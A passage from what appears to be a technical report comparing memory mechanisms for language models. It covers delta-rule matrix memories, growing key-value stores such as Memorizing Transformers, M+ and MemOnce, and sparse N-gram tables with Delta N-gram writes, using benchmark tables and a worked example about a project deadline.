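With β = 1, the corrected Heron key would return (2, 0) instead of (5, 1). With β = ½, the old value disappears and the new one comes back at half strength, which training can compensate for by making values or corrections larger. But storing the Heron deadline this firmly after one mention also halves the strength of every association whose key is perpendicular to k, which the plain delta rule would leave unchanged.

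### How often δ-mem writes, and how it learns to

Lei and colleagues compare three ways of writing. The token version writes at every token, which preserves detail but also lets formatting and repeated phrases change the state. The message version averages the internal vectors of all tokens in a message and writes once. "The Heron project is due on 14 March" would then change the state once instead of about ten times, but if the user mentions the date in a long message about other things, the average may contain very little of it. The third version writes at every token into four separate 8×8 matrices per layer and joins the four results when reading. Different matrices can then hold different kinds of information, which should reduce interference, but this version has four times as many trained parameters.

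Training uses context removal, in which the system writes a document into the memory and the frozen backbone then has to answer a question without seeing the document. The training data were 2,219 examples from QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, with documents of up to about 8,000 tokens. A single pass in batches of 32 makes about 70 updates, which is very little training for learning to write and read.

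### Results with an 8×8 state

The main tests leave the history in the context, so they measure whether δ-mem helps a model that already has the relevant text. Lei and colleagues average the scores on five benchmarks: LoCoMo, HotpotQA (questions that require combining documents), MemoryAgentBench (retaining and using a long history), IFEval (following instructions) and GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions). The column for replaced facts gives scores on a part of MemoryAgentBench that tests whether a model uses later information in place of earlier information.

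| Qwen3-4B-Instruct with | Average | HotpotQA, exact match | MemoryAgentBench | Replaced facts | LoCoMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no memory | 46.8 | 42.4 | 29.5 | 14.4 | 40.8 |
| BM25 RAG (retrieves past text) | 44.6 | 40.4 | 24.5 | 15.0 | 36.7 |
| LLMLingua-2 (shortens the history) | 43.0 | 36.9 | 15.6 | 8.6 | 41.0 |
| MemoryBank (keeps text entries) | 43.9 | – | 17.7 | 9.9 | 38.1 |
| Context2LoRA (stores in an adapter) | 44.9 | 37.9 | 32.5 | 17.8 | 48.1 |
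| MemGen (stores in added parameters) | 30.7 | 5.4 | 29.6 | 14.4 | 40.1 |
| MLP Memory (separate memory network) | 22.9 | 10.9 | 28.8 | 14.4 | 26.9 |
| δ-mem, per token | 51.7 | 49.4 | 36.5 | 15.9 | 46.5 |
| δ-mem, per message | 51.4 | 49.2 | 37.8 | 16.5 | 47.1 |
| δ-mem, four matrices | 50.7 | 46.9 | 38.9 | 17.0 | 49.1 |

On average, every version of δ-mem beat all six other memory methods, but those six all scored below the model with no memory. The 4.9-point gain over the unmodified model is therefore more meaningful. Instruction following hardly changed, and the science scores rose or fell by about two points, so the additions do not seem to have harmed the backbone's general abilities much.

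The largest gain was on another part of MemoryAgentBench, learning to classify inputs from examples in the history, where the message version raised the score from 26.1 to 50.5. On the larger Qwen3-8B, the same version only raised it from 12.8 to 19.5. The delta rule should help most with replaced facts, but δ-mem scored at most 17.0 on them, slightly below Context2LoRA, which has no delta rule. Although the delta rule replaces values exactly in theory, it evidently does not ensure that a language model will give the new Heron date.

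Some of the improvement probably comes from training on question answering, not from memory. SmolLM3-3B, a smaller model, had an exact-match score of only 1.7 on HotpotQA, even with the documents in its context. The best version of δ-mem raised the score to 31.6, and Context2LoRA to 30.3. An exact match must have the same wording as the reference answer, so both methods most likely taught the model to answer briefly.

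Lei and colleagues also removed the history from the context, leaving only the memory, which is much closer to the Heron assistant's situation. Exact match on HotpotQA rose from 0.08% without the memory to 6.48% with it, and the score on LoCoMo rose from 3.49 to 8.05. With the history in context, δ-mem had scored 46.9 to 49.4 on both HotpotQA and, at best, LoCoMo, so the memory recovered only a small part of what the text contained. Some of the correct answers may also have been guesses. δ-mem scored 3.97% on the questions that require finding one document by way of another, which implies roughly 16% on HotpotQA's other type, comparison questions, where the answer is often yes, no or one of two names in the question. Erasing the trained system's matrices just before the question, as Larson did in a smaller network, would show how much of the gain came from them.

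### Memories that are themselves small networks

A matrix memory is a neural network with one linear layer. The key is its input, the value is its target output, and each write with the delta rule is one training step. A network with several layers can replace the matrix and represent relations between keys and values that no single matrix can.

*Metalearned Neural Memory* did this in 2019 with a memory of three layers. Reading passes a key through the network and takes its output as the value. One version writes by taking a gradient step on the squared difference between this output and the wanted value. The gradient has to pass backwards through the layers one after another, and training the writer then requires gradients of gradients. The other version uses a learned rule to avoid both. For each layer, a trained function predicts from the value what the layer's output z ought to be, and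 the write moves the layer's matrix M towards that prediction z′:

M ← M − β(z − z′)yᵀ

Here y is the layer's input. This is the delta rule applied to each layer separately, with targets that the system has learned to set, and all layers can change at the same time. On bAbI, a set of 20 artificial question-answering tasks, the average error was 0.55% with the learned rule, 3.2% with the gradient version, and 12.8% with the earlier Differentiable Neural Computer, a successor to the Neural Turing Machine. However, a look-up table was better than the compact network at sorting items by priority.

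Titans applies the gradient version to language models. For every token, the system computes a key and a value and measures the loss ℓ = ‖M(k) − v‖², where M(k) is the output of the memory network for that key. It then changes all the parameters of M:

U ← ηU − θ∇ℓ

M ← (1 − α)M + U

The forget gate is 1 − α, θ is the write strength, and U carries forward a share η of earlier changes (momentum). The system computes α, θ and η from the input. If M is a single matrix and α and η are zero, the update is the delta rule with β = 2θ.

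Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient "surprise" because it is large when the memory's output is far from the value. They introduced momentum because the gradient may become very small after a surprising event, so that important information that follows is not stored. However, U contains the gradients of earlier pairs, so by the formula, momentum mainly continues to write those pairs and does not write later ones more strongly.

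The full memory, used without attention, found the hidden number in 80.2% of 16,000-token texts, compared with 5.4% for DeltaNet. It scored 92.7% on a set of long-context tasks. This score fell to 85.3% when a matrix replaced the deep network, to 85.6% without the forget gate, and to 87.1% without momentum. The extra layers therefore help about as much as the forget gate, but they make training slower.

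Later work suggests that momentum does not always help. *Decision Titan* (2026) used the same kind of memory for an agent in a maze. Runs without momentum peaked only slightly lower, and one under-trained run could explain the difference. Other successors changed the gradient step. *VisionHOPE* (2026) explains that the Nested Learning approach uses a method called Delta Gradient Descent, which starts from an objective whose gradient step is purely additive and adds a correction based on what the memory currently returns for the key. The correction is meant for streams whose successive inputs are very similar, such as a user's repeated remarks about one project.

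### What stays fixed

Titans changes the parameters of its memory network by gradient descent while it is in use. Unlike in continued training of the whole model, the attention weights, the matrices that compute keys, values and queries, and the weights that compute the gates all stay fixed after ordinary training. Irie and Gershman call the fixed parameters slow weights and the changing ones fast weights. Hinton and Plaut had already combined slowly and quickly changing weights in 1987, and in the early 1990s Schmidhuber trained one network to change the fast weights of another. This report treats fast weights as memory, including the 8×8 matrices of δ-mem, although writing to those matrices would not usually be called training a model.

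Because of this separation, a service can keep a separate memory for each user and clear it to return the model to its original state. Bennett, Zollo and Zemel (2026) similarly argue in *Tell Me What To Learn* that neural memory reduces catastrophic forgetting because the model's own parameters do not change. Their system also lets a user state in words what to store from a document and what to ignore, whereas the gates in Titans and δ-mem follow a policy learned in training. But the separation protects only the model's fixed weights. Items in the memory can still interfere with one another, as the Heron and Kestrel deadlines did.

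The network's fixed weights also have to suit the memory. Behrouz and colleagues trained the two together from the beginning, in models of up to 760 million parameters, rather than attaching the memory to an existing frozen model. *Titans Revisited* (Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri, 2025) tested a new implementation, built because no official code was available. Including the memory improved results. In a film recommendation task, for example, a measure of how highly the system ranked the right film rose from 0.34 to 0.43. The researchers then froze all of a trained model except the memory, which kept learning from new news articles. Accuracy at filling in missing words changed only in the fourth decimal place over 50 passes, then slowly declined.

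This test is weak evidence about storing facts because the model filled in only about one missing word in twenty correctly to begin with, and the task did not require particular facts from the articles. Di Nepi and colleagues suggest that the frozen weights may have kept producing keys and values that no longer suited the changing memory. Lei and colleagues reduced this risk by training new projections and corrections for their frozen backbone before use, but their memory still recovered very little when the history was gone.

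## Adding entries to a memory that grows

A growing memory stores the Heron and Kestrel deadlines in separate entries, so writing one does not change the other. But the system has to search the entries whenever it reads, and the search may miss a stored item.

Pickett, Al-Rfou and colleagues (2016), in *A Growing Long-term Episodic & Semantic Memory*, proposed such a store because a fixed number of weights limits how much a network can ever learn. In their design, a write simply stores a key and a value, and a read returns a few values whose keys are closest to the query. Their experiments, on recordings of Atari games, were preliminary, but later systems work in much the same way:

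```
Write(memory, input):
    compute a key k and a value v from the input
    append (k, v) to the memory

Read(input, memory):
    compute a query q from the input
    find the n entries whose keys have the largest q·k
    return the sum of their values, weighted by softmax(q·k / √d)
```

Memory-based Parameter Adaptation uses the entries it retrieves to temporarily adjust a network's weights. Some knowledge editors store each correction as an entry, and text retrieval puts stored passages into the model's context.

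The read is ordinary attention restricted to the nearest entries. *Human-inspired Episodic Memory for Infinite Context LLMs* (2024) sets out the formulas for both, which differ only in the entries they include. If full attention would give the omitted entries a total share of ε, then

full output = (1 − ε) × restricted output + ε × weighted average of the omitted values

The two outputs are therefore close if ε is small, but in a large store ε may not be small. Suppose there are 10,000 entries, and the Heron question scores 4 against the Heron key and 1 against every other key. Full attention gives the Heron value a share of only 0.2%, because thousands of weak matches together outweigh the good one. Reading only the 32 nearest entries raises the share to 39%, so the restricted read approximates full attention poorly here but gives a better answer.

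### A memory for rare events

In *Learning to Remember Rare Events*, Kaiser, Roy and colleagues (2017) added a memory of separate entries to networks that classify images or translate sentences. The memory had a maximum size, which was half a million entries in one experiment. Each entry had a key, a value and an age. The key was the network's internal vector for an example, and the value was the correct answer, such as a class or a word. To read from the memory, the network found the key nearest to its vector for the current input and returned that key's value.

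If the module already returns the correct value for a query, it replaces the nearest key with the average of that key and the query, scaled to length 1, and resets the entry's age to zero. Otherwise, it writes the query and the correct value over one of the oldest entries. Each write adds one to the age of every other entry, so entries that keep returning the correct value stay in memory.

Choosing the nearest key has no useful gradient, so Kaiser and colleagues trained the queries and keys with a separate error:

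error = max(0, q·k₋ − q·k₊ + 0.1)

Here k₊ is the nearest key with the correct value and k₋ is the nearest key with a wrong value. The error is zero when k₊ matches the query better than k₋ by at least 0.1.

The researchers then tested whether a translation system could learn from new examples with its weights fixed. They took a set of English sentences with German translations, wrote every other sentence to the memory, and tested the system on the rest. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, rose from 23.16 to 23.60. The gain is small, but neighbouring sentences can only help translate the words they share. To check that the memory worked, the researchers also stored the translations of the test sentences, and the score was 31.11.

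This module would handle the Heron correction only in part. It would return 14 March, which is now wrong, and write 21 March as a new entry. The 14 March entry would stay until it became one of the oldest, and the module would answer a later question with whichever date had the closer key.

### Memorizing Transformers

Wu, Rabe and colleagues (2022), in *Memorizing Transformers*, built a store from the keys and values that a language model computes anyway. Their model reads a long document 512 tokens at a time. After each portion, the system appends the keys and values from one attention layer to the memory. In later portions, every token's query attends to the current text as usual and, separately, to the 32 nearest entries in the memory. The layer then mixes the two results:

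output = g × memory result + (1 − g) × local result

Each attention head has its own g, a number between 0 and 1 that is learned during training and does not depend on the input. After training, most heads relied almost entirely on the memory.

Training does not send gradients into the stored entries, so prediction errors cannot correct how the model wrote them. Systems that backpropagate through writes have to keep training episodes short, but without that limit, Wu and colleagues could use memories of up to 262,000 tokens. The model still learns to produce useful keys, presumably because the same layer also uses keys to attend to the current text, where gradients do reach them. However, the weights keep changing during training, so older keys gradually stop matching new queries. This mismatch does not develop when the weights are fixed.

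A memory of 8,192 tokens reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 3.29 to 2.49 on mathematics papers and from 13.71 to 12.29 on books. The model with this memory did about as well on the mathematics papers as an ordinary transformer with five times as many weights. Most of the improvement came from a small share of tokens, mainly rare words such as proper names, citations and function names. When the model was about to name a lemma in a formal proof, it retrieved the body of that lemma in eight of the ten cases the researchers checked. The Heron deadline is similar, since the model cannot predict it from its weights and needs the exact value.

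A memory can also be added to a model that has already been trained. Giving an ordinary billion-parameter model a memory and training it for another 4% of its original training time closed 85% of the performance gap between it and a model trained with a memory from the start.

### Searching quickly

Comparing the query with every key takes time proportional to the number of entries. Kaiser and colleagues found this fast enough on graphics processors for up to half a million entries, because it is a single matrix multiplication. For larger stores, they describe locality-sensitive hashing, which draws random vectors and records one bit for each, showing whether its dot product with the key is positive. These bits determine the key's bucket. Similar vectors tend to have similar bits, so the system searches only buckets whose bits resemble the query's.

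This search can miss a good match. Two vectors at an angle θ have the same value for a given bit with probability 1 − θ/180°. For vectors of length 1 with a dot product of 0.9, the angle is about 26°, and all eight bits match only 29% of the time. A system has to search several neighbouring buckets to be reasonably sure of finding the key.

Wu and colleagues used an approximate search that found about 90% of the true nearest entries, and less accurate searches did not noticeably harm the model's predictions. Missed entries probably matter less in long documents, which repeat important names and definitions, so another entry can often replace a missing one. But if the search misses a deadline that a user mentioned only once, no other entry can supply it.

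### When the store is full

A growing memory still needs a size limit. The simplest rule is to drop the oldest entries, as Wu and colleagues do. This works well for corrections, because if a user changes a deadline from 14 March to 21 March, the 14 March entry is dropped first. However, the rule also drops a deadline that is still valid if the user mentioned it long ago.

*MEMORYLLM* (2024) describes a system that drops entries at random. Every layer of a language model has a pool of N vectors, called memory tokens, and together the pools contain about a billion numbers. To write a passage, the model processes it together with the most recent memory tokens and produces K new ones for each layer. The system then discards K randomly chosen old ones. After n further writes, the expected share of a passage's memory tokens that remain is

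(1 − K/N)ⁿ

A later version of the system has 12,800 memory tokens per layer. For every 512 tokens of text, it writes 256 new memory tokens and drops 256 old ones at random. A passage loses half of its memory tokens after about 34 writes, or some 17,500 tokens of text. About 36% remain after 50 writes, and about 2% after 200. If the system dropped the oldest tokens first, the passage would remain complete for almost 50 writes and then disappear. Because the dropping is random, a correction may lose more of its memory tokens than the statement it corrects.

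Merging entries also saves space. Kaiser and colleagues merge two examples with the same answer by averaging their keys. MemoryLLM also tests merging old and new memory, but prefers random dropping because it leaves the most recent passage complete.

*M+* (Wang, Krotov and colleagues, 2025), built on Llama-3.1-8B, moves the dropped memory tokens to a long-term pool in ordinary computer memory. This pool can hold 150,000 tokens per layer, and the system discards the oldest only when it is full. For each question, the system retrieves 2,560 memory tokens per layer from the long-term pool and adds them to the 10,240 in the short-term pool. It also sorts the retrieved tokens by age, so their order can indicate which of two Heron dates is more recent. Memorizing Transformers gives the model no position information for retrieved entries.

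To test retention, Wang and colleagues gave the model a passage, then unrelated passages, then a question about the original one. The long-term pool extended recall from about 50,000 tokens of intervening text to more than 160,000.

### Stored but not found

If the key of the Heron sentence is not among the nearest, its value contributes nothing to the answer, even though the entry is intact. This can easily happen when the user rewords the question. The scores below are invented for illustration, with a read that uses the two nearest entries:

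| Stored sentence | "When is the Heron project due?" | "By what date must we be finished with Heron?" |
|---|---|---|
| The Heron project is due on 14 March | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| The Heron budget is due for review | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| We must be finished with Kestrel by 2 April | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| I finished work late yesterday | 1.0 | 2.4 |

The original wording retrieves the Heron deadline with a share of 82%. The reworded question retrieves the Kestrel deadline and the remark about working late, so the assistant may well answer 2 April. Full attention over all four entries would still give the Heron deadline a share of 22%. In a fixed-size matrix, an imperfect match weakens the answer gradually, but here the answer is lost as soon as two other entries score higher.

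As a memory grows, a search that retrieves a fixed number of entries becomes more likely to miss relevant ones. Wu and colleagues compared memories of 8,192 and 32,000 tokens on one mathematics paper. The larger memory improved predictions on average, but some got worse, possibly because relevant entries were no longer among the nearest 32.

Wang and colleagues tracked the 256 memory tokens that contained the answer to a question. M+ retrieved about 30% of those in the long-term pool, while random selection from the full pool of 81,276 tokens would have retrieved about 3%. Although M+ misses most of the relevant tokens, it can sometimes still answer the question because the content of a passage is spread over many of them.

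How the M+ search is trained may explain some of the misses. Two small networks in each layer compute a short key for every stored memory token and a query for the current text. During training, the system writes all but the last part of a document to memory and then processes the last part. The networks learn to give high scores to memory tokens from this document and low scores to tokens that were already in memory. This teaches them to recognise text that belongs together, which is not quite the same as finding the sentence that answers a question. Even so, M+ did considerably better with these networks than when it selected memory tokens by the model's own attention scores.

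Retrieving larger units avoids returning only fragments of a passage. For example, Bennett and colleagues reused the M+ store, grouped its memory tokens by document, and compared each whole document with the question.

### How MemOnce writes and reads

*MemOnce* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 1 December 2026) combines a growing store with strong compression in an adapted version of Qwen3.5-4B. Eight of that model's 32 layers use attention and the others use the gated delta rule, so the backbone already contains fixed-size matrix memories. MemOnce resets these after every segment of text and relies on its store for everything older.

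To add an entry, the model processes a segment of up to 512 tokens, and the system keeps the final layer's internal vectors, or states, for only the last eighth of them (64 for a full segment). These states can contain information from the whole segment because each token attends to the tokens before it. A small network also turns the last state into an index vector of 1,024 numbers, which serves as the segment's key. The model can encode several segments at once because encoding doesn't depend on the long-term store.

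The 16 most recent segments stay on the accelerator, and older ones move to ordinary memory or a solid-state drive. When a question arrives, the system does the following:

```
process the question together with the 16 recent segments
compute a query from the question's last state
find the 64 older segments with the most similar index vectors
load their states and put them in chronological order
add the states of the 16 recent segments
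for each of the 8 attention layers:
    turn the states into keys and values for that layer
generate the whole answer with these keys and values
```

MemOnce stores one set of states and searches it once, whereas M+ stores separate vectors for every layer and searches them layer by layer. In MemOnce, a trained projection for each attention layer decodes the states in the loop. With a history of 128,000 tokens, MemOnce took 64 milliseconds to encode the question, search and load, while retrieval in M+ took 773 milliseconds.

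Searching only once can fail when the system needs one fact to find another. Suppose one session contains the fact that Anna leads Heron, another contains Heron's deadline, and the user asks when Anna's project is due. The query may match the segment about Anna but not the one with the deadline, and the system does not search again while it answers. Retrieving 64 segments makes it more likely that both are included.

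The system also has to find a segment through a single vector. If the user mentions the Heron deadline early in a segment and then talks about holidays, the last state must still contain enough about Heron for the question to match. Training encourages this directly. Nie and colleagues used a larger model to answer questions about a million conversations and mark the turns that contained the evidence. The training error was

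−log p(answer) − 0.1 × log [exp(s₊/0.1) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ/0.1)]

where s₊ is the similarity between the question and a segment with evidence, and the sum runs over all the stored segments. The second term falls when the relevant segment scores higher than the others, so this search learns to find evidence and not just related text. The backbone's weights stay frozen. Training changes only the index network, the decoding projections and a LoRA adapter, which is active while the model writes segments or computes queries but not while it generates answers.

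When used as an ordinary search tool, the trained index found 86.2% of the relevant passages in LongMemEval, another benchmark of long conversations, among its first ten results, but only 52.5% of those in LoCoMo. It therefore still misses many passages in some kinds of conversation, although a system that retrieves 64 segments will miss fewer.

### Active memory and stored memory

At one million tokens, the ordinary KV cache of Qwen3.5-4B takes 32.05 GB, while the states that MemOnce selects for a question take 25 MB. Nie and colleagues report this as a 1,313-fold reduction, but it covers only the active memory, which is limited to 80 segments. The complete store takes 640 MB at one million tokens, which is still about 51 times smaller than the KV cache. It grows in proportion to the text, so ten million tokens would need 6.4 GB.

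| Context length | KV cache | MemOnce, active | MemOnce, stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 1.05 GB | 20 MB | 20 MB |
| 128,000 tokens | 4.05 GB | 25 MB | 80 MB |
| 512,000 tokens | 16.05 GB | 25 MB | 320 MB |
| 1 million tokens | 32.05 GB | 25 MB | 640 MB |

Even on the accelerator, MemOnce's memory use grows slightly with the number of tokens, because the index vectors stay there. They take up 2 KB per segment and reach 4 MB at one million tokens. The 25 MB figure is also for the states before decoding. The backbone uses about 32 KB of keys and values per token, so decoding all 5,120 active states produces about 160 MB. With that figure, the reduction is still about 200-fold.

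M+ needs 2.5 GB of active memory and 35.9 GB of storage at the same length, more than Qwen's entire KV cache. Its long-term pool is also full by then. M+ stores 256 memory tokens for every 512 tokens of text, so the pool's 150,000 memory tokens cover roughly the last 300,000 tokens of a history, and anything earlier is lost.

When the history is long, MemOnce also speeds up prefill, the processing of the input before the model produces its first token. At one million tokens, prefill fell from 287 to 41 seconds because tokens in MemOnce attend only to nearby text, not to the whole history. Generation sped up from 8.4 to 29.3 tokens per second. With 32,000 tokens, however, MemOnce's prefill was slower than the ordinary model's (1.38 seconds compared with 0.87).

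### Results against full context, M+ and Metis

Nie and colleagues tested the adapted model on five benchmarks of increasing length. The MemBench questions concern facts that change during a conversation, as the Heron deadline does. PersonaMem asks multiple-choice questions about a user's preferences and history. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| System | MemBench, 4,000 tokens | LoCoMo, 21,000 | LongMemEval, 115,000 | PersonaMem, 128,000 | PersonaMem, 1 million | Average |
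|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, full context | 82.6 | 69.6 | 42.2 | 43.5 | 33.6 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, text retrieval | 70.7 | 45.1 | 52.4 | 51.0 | 45.2 | 52.9 |
| M+ | 66.9 | 46.4 | 27.4 | 38.4 | 27.8 | 41.4 |
| δ-mem | 46.7 | 16.9 | 11.2 | 40.0 | 31.6 | 29.3 |
| Metis | 47.5 | 9.4 | 7.4 | 37.6 | 37.2 | 27.8 |
| MemOnce, 16 recent segments only | 72.5 | 20.1 | 14.0 | 40.2 | 37.4 | 36.8 |
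| MemOnce | 84.3 | 67.0 | 47.4 | 53.6 | 48.0 | 60.1 |

MemOnce's average is 5.77 percentage points higher than the same model's with the full history in its context. Latent memories rarely do better than full context, but most of the gain comes from PersonaMem, where random guessing would score 25%. On the longer version of PersonaMem, MemOnce beat full context even when it could use only its 16 most recent segments. Part of its advantage there probably comes from the model not having to process a million tokens of mostly irrelevant text. MemOnce also had the benefit of training on a million conversations. On LoCoMo, it did slightly worse than full context.

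MemOnce keeps both dates after the Heron correction, but its result on MemBench is encouraging. It answered questions about changed facts at least as well as the full-context model did. Putting the retrieved segments in chronological order may help, because it lets the model tell which date was given later.

The margin over M+ is 18.68 points, though some of the difference may come from M+'s older backbone, Llama-3.1-8B. The margin over Metis is 32.27 points, and this comparison is better matched because both systems use Qwen3.5-4B.

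*Metis* (2026) uses a memory of fixed size instead of a growing store. It adds memory matrices to the attention layers of a frozen backbone and updates them with a gated delta rule, without computing gradients during use. A trained component selects which tokens to write. Metis's developers describe it as an early research system, not a complete replacement for external memory. When Nie and colleagues retrained Metis on data like their own, its average rose to 31.8, so the difference in training explains only a little of the gap.

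Metis can be better at recall than these scores suggest. *RPMem* (2026) tested it on another benchmark, PERMA, where the version with four billion parameters answered 72.5% of questions correctly, the nine-billion version 80.2%, and the 27-billion version 78.4%, so a larger backbone did not reliably help. Further training of the memory writer on one of PERMA's tasks raised the nine-billion version's score on that task from 80.5% to 87.0%. A fixed-size memory evidently works much better when it is trained on tasks similar to those it will be used for.

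A full memory can also interfere with unrelated tasks. Nie and colleagues loaded 32,000 tokens into each system, then gave it general knowledge, science and arithmetic questions. MemOnce averaged 66.0%, close to the unmodified model's 65.9%. Metis averaged 43.4%, mainly because its arithmetic score fell to 23.5% from the unmodified model's 92.0%. MemOnce probably interferes less because attention can ignore decoded entries that don't match.

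### What the compression loses

Nie and colleagues conclude from an ablation that discarding seven eighths of the states barely affects performance. They trained models of about 400 million parameters from scratch, and average accuracy fell only from 52.6% with all the states to 52.4% with an eighth of them. But the eight tests consisted mostly of short common-sense and science questions, which hardly require a memory. Perplexity, a more sensitive measure, rose by 9% on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, from 19.28 to 21.08. For models of about a billion parameters, it rose by 6%.

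Nie and colleagues did not repeat the five memory benchmarks without compression, so those benchmarks give only indirect evidence of its effect. On LoCoMo, MemOnce scored 2.5 points below full context. Retrieving 128 older segments instead of 64 lowered the score by a point, which suggests that missed segments are not the main cause of the gap and that some details were missing from the states themselves. On LongMemEval, text retrieval scored five points higher than MemOnce. Nie and colleagues attribute this to text retrieval's use of uncompressed passages, from which a model can copy an answer word for word. With 500 questions, the difference could partly be chance.

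Compression is likely to damage details such as exact dates. The 64 states of a segment can easily preserve the fact that the user discussed the Heron schedule, and a question about Heron may well retrieve that segment, but the states must also distinguish 14 March from 21 March. To look for signs that the model favours facts when it writes to memory, Nie and colleagues inserted factual statements into filler text. In the middle and later layers, the tokens whose states the system keeps attended more to the facts than to filler of the same length. This suggests that the model does favour facts, but attention to a date does not guarantee that the stored states contain it exactly.

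## Writing into a large table with few entries changed at a time

A third kind of memory is a very large table of fixed size, and the system reads and writes only a few of its rows for each input. Writing to a hundred rows in a table of hundreds of millions leaves all the others unchanged, whereas a write to the 8×8 matrix of δ-mem typically changes every number. The system computes the row numbers from the input, either with a fixed formula applied to the last few tokens or with learned keys, so it does not have to search through everything it has stored.

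### Tables indexed by recent tokens

Some recent language models contain such a table. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Engram, which looks up N-grams, or runs of N successive tokens. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ different runs of three, far too many to give each its own row, so Engram uses a hash function, a fixed formula that turns an N-gram into an arbitrary-looking row number. Unrelated N-grams can land on the same row, which is called a collision. To reduce the effect of collisions, Engram uses several hash functions, each with its own table, and joins the rows they return. Two N-grams that collide in one table will almost certainly have different rows in the others.

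The rows contain the same vectors whatever the surrounding text, so Engram scales what it retrieves by a gate:

gate = sigmoid(h·k / √d)

Here h is the model's internal vector at the current position, k is a key computed from the retrieved rows, and both are normalised. The gate can fall towards zero when the rows do not suit the context, for example because of a collision or because a phrase has two meanings.

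Because the row numbers depend only on the tokens, a system can fetch the rows from ordinary computer memory before the model needs them. Cheng and colleagues kept a table of 100 billion parameters there and lost less than 3% in speed. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes the same approach in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion parameters and another 51 billion in N-gram tables. The model reads these tables at its second layer.

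Some models barely use their tables. *Think Twice* (2026) reports on two models whose average gates were between 0.0001 and 0.0031 after pretraining, which is practically closed. One suggested cause is collisions, because each table had only about 1.73 million rows for 805 billion tokens of training text. Another is that the models' first layers already combined neighbouring tokens. *TF-Engram* (2026) also warns that a row shared by unrelated phrases can become an ambiguous mixture.

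### Shared rows and reworded questions

In all these models, the table is part of the weights and stays fixed after ordinary training. If a system writes to such a table during use, two facts can interfere only through rows that both of them use, unlike in a small matrix. A row number acts as a key with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else, so the keys of any two rows are perpendicular, and writing to one row does not affect another.

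The Heron sentence shows how this works in practice. If every word counts as one token and capitals don't matter, "The Heron project is due on 14 March" contains seven pairs and six triples of successive words. The table below counts how many of these 13 N-grams also occur in other sentences:

| Sentence | Shared N-grams | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The Heron project is due on 21 March | 9 | "Heron project", "due on" |
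| The Kestrel project is due on 2 April | 5 | "is due", "due on" |
| When is the Heron project due? | 3 | "the Heron", "Heron project" |
| By what date must we be finished with Heron? | 0 | – |

The correction shares most of its rows with the original, which should help it replace the old date. But the Kestrel deadline shares more rows with the Heron sentence than either question does. The reworded question shares none, so unless there is a collision, the model answers it exactly as if nobody had mentioned the Heron deadline. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) identifies the same two difficulties in editing facts through these tables: a rephrased fact uses different N-grams, and short or common N-grams also occur in unrelated text.

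### How Delta N-gram writes

Delta N-gram, which Wu presented in October 2026, writes into the N-gram table of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Training only this table had disturbed the model's internal vectors less than training adapters, as Wu (2026) found in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, but each of those updates required backpropagation and overwrote the pretrained rows. The new system leaves the pretrained table T⁰ unchanged and keeps everything it writes in a separate patch Δ. The model reads the sum:

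T = T⁰ + Δ

The patch is sparse, meaning it contains only the rows the system has written. The full table has 51 billion parameters, arranged in roughly 320 million rows of 160 numbers each. At every position, the model reads 16 of these rows, eight for the last two tokens and eight for the last three.

A small network with 4.1 million parameters, the writer, decides what goes into the patch. The system divides new text into blocks of up to 512 tokens and handles each block as follows:

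```
run the frozen model over the block
for each token and each of the 16 hash functions:
    find the row number j
    compute a target v and a gate β
for each row j that occurs in the block:
    w = average of its gates β
    A = average of its products βv
    Δ[j] = (1 − w) Δ[j] + A
```

The target is a vector of 160 numbers that the writer proposes for the row, and the gate is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how far the row moves towards it. The writer computes both from the model's final internal vector at the token, the average of these vectors over the next four tokens, a summary of the whole block, and a code for the hash function. At "Heron project", the next four words are "is due on 14", so the writer's input includes part of the date when it writes to this row. The gate also depends on the row's current patch and on how many blocks have already written to the row, so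 the writer can learn to leave a row unchanged if it already contains the right value.

Suppose that the row for "due on" has the patch (2, 0), with two components instead of 160, and that the phrase occurs three times in a block. The writer proposes (4, 2) with a gate of 0.6 for the first occurrence and (0, 4) with a gate of 0.3 for the second. For the third, the gate is 0. The averages and the new patch are then

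w = (0.6 + 0.3 + 0) / 3 = 0.3

A = [0.6 × (4, 2) + 0.3 × (0, 4)] / 3 = (0.8, 0.8)

new Δ = 0.7 × (2, 0) + (0.8, 0.8) = (2.2, 0.8)

If the pretrained row is (1, −1), the model now reads (3.2, −0.2). The update is a form of the delta rule because each occurrence moves the row in proportion to the difference between its target and the current patch.

Averaging keeps the rows bounded. If a phrase occurs twenty times in a block, each time with a gate of 0.25, the average gate is 0.25 and the row keeps three quarters of its old patch. If the system added the gates instead, their sum would be 5 and the old patch would be multiplied by −4, or by −1,024 after five such blocks. With averaging, the new patch is a weighted average of the old patch and the targets, so it is never longer than the longest target. This limit depends only on the writer, however, so a patch can still be large compared with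 the pretrained row beneath it. Averaging also dilutes rare information. If only one of the twenty occurrences matters and the others have gates of 0, the row moves at most a twentieth of the way to the target.

The training program splits ordinary documents into blocks. The model predicts each block using the memory of the earlier ones, and the writer then stores that block in memory. Prediction errors pass back through all the writes to the writer, the only part being trained. Training used 100 million tokens of text and no questions or labels. After training, the system needs only forward passes.

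Wu tested a plain writer, which processes new text with only the pretrained table, and a delta writer, which also uses the current patch. The delta writer can therefore use what it has already stored when it processes new text, but it must process blocks one after another.

### Recall of single facts

Before working with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, Wu built a prototype on a model with 0.6 billion parameters and an initially empty table, and trained its writer to answer questions. The test used 16 invented worlds. In each world, the system wrote one fact, answered a question about it, wrote a second fact, and answered questions about both. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 16:

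| Method | First fact, after the first write | First fact, after the second write | Second fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writer | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| Gradient updates, lower learning rate | 16 | 2 | 16 |
| Gradient updates, higher learning rate | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| Both facts in context | 16 | 16 | 14 |
| Text retrieval | 16 | 16 | 14 |

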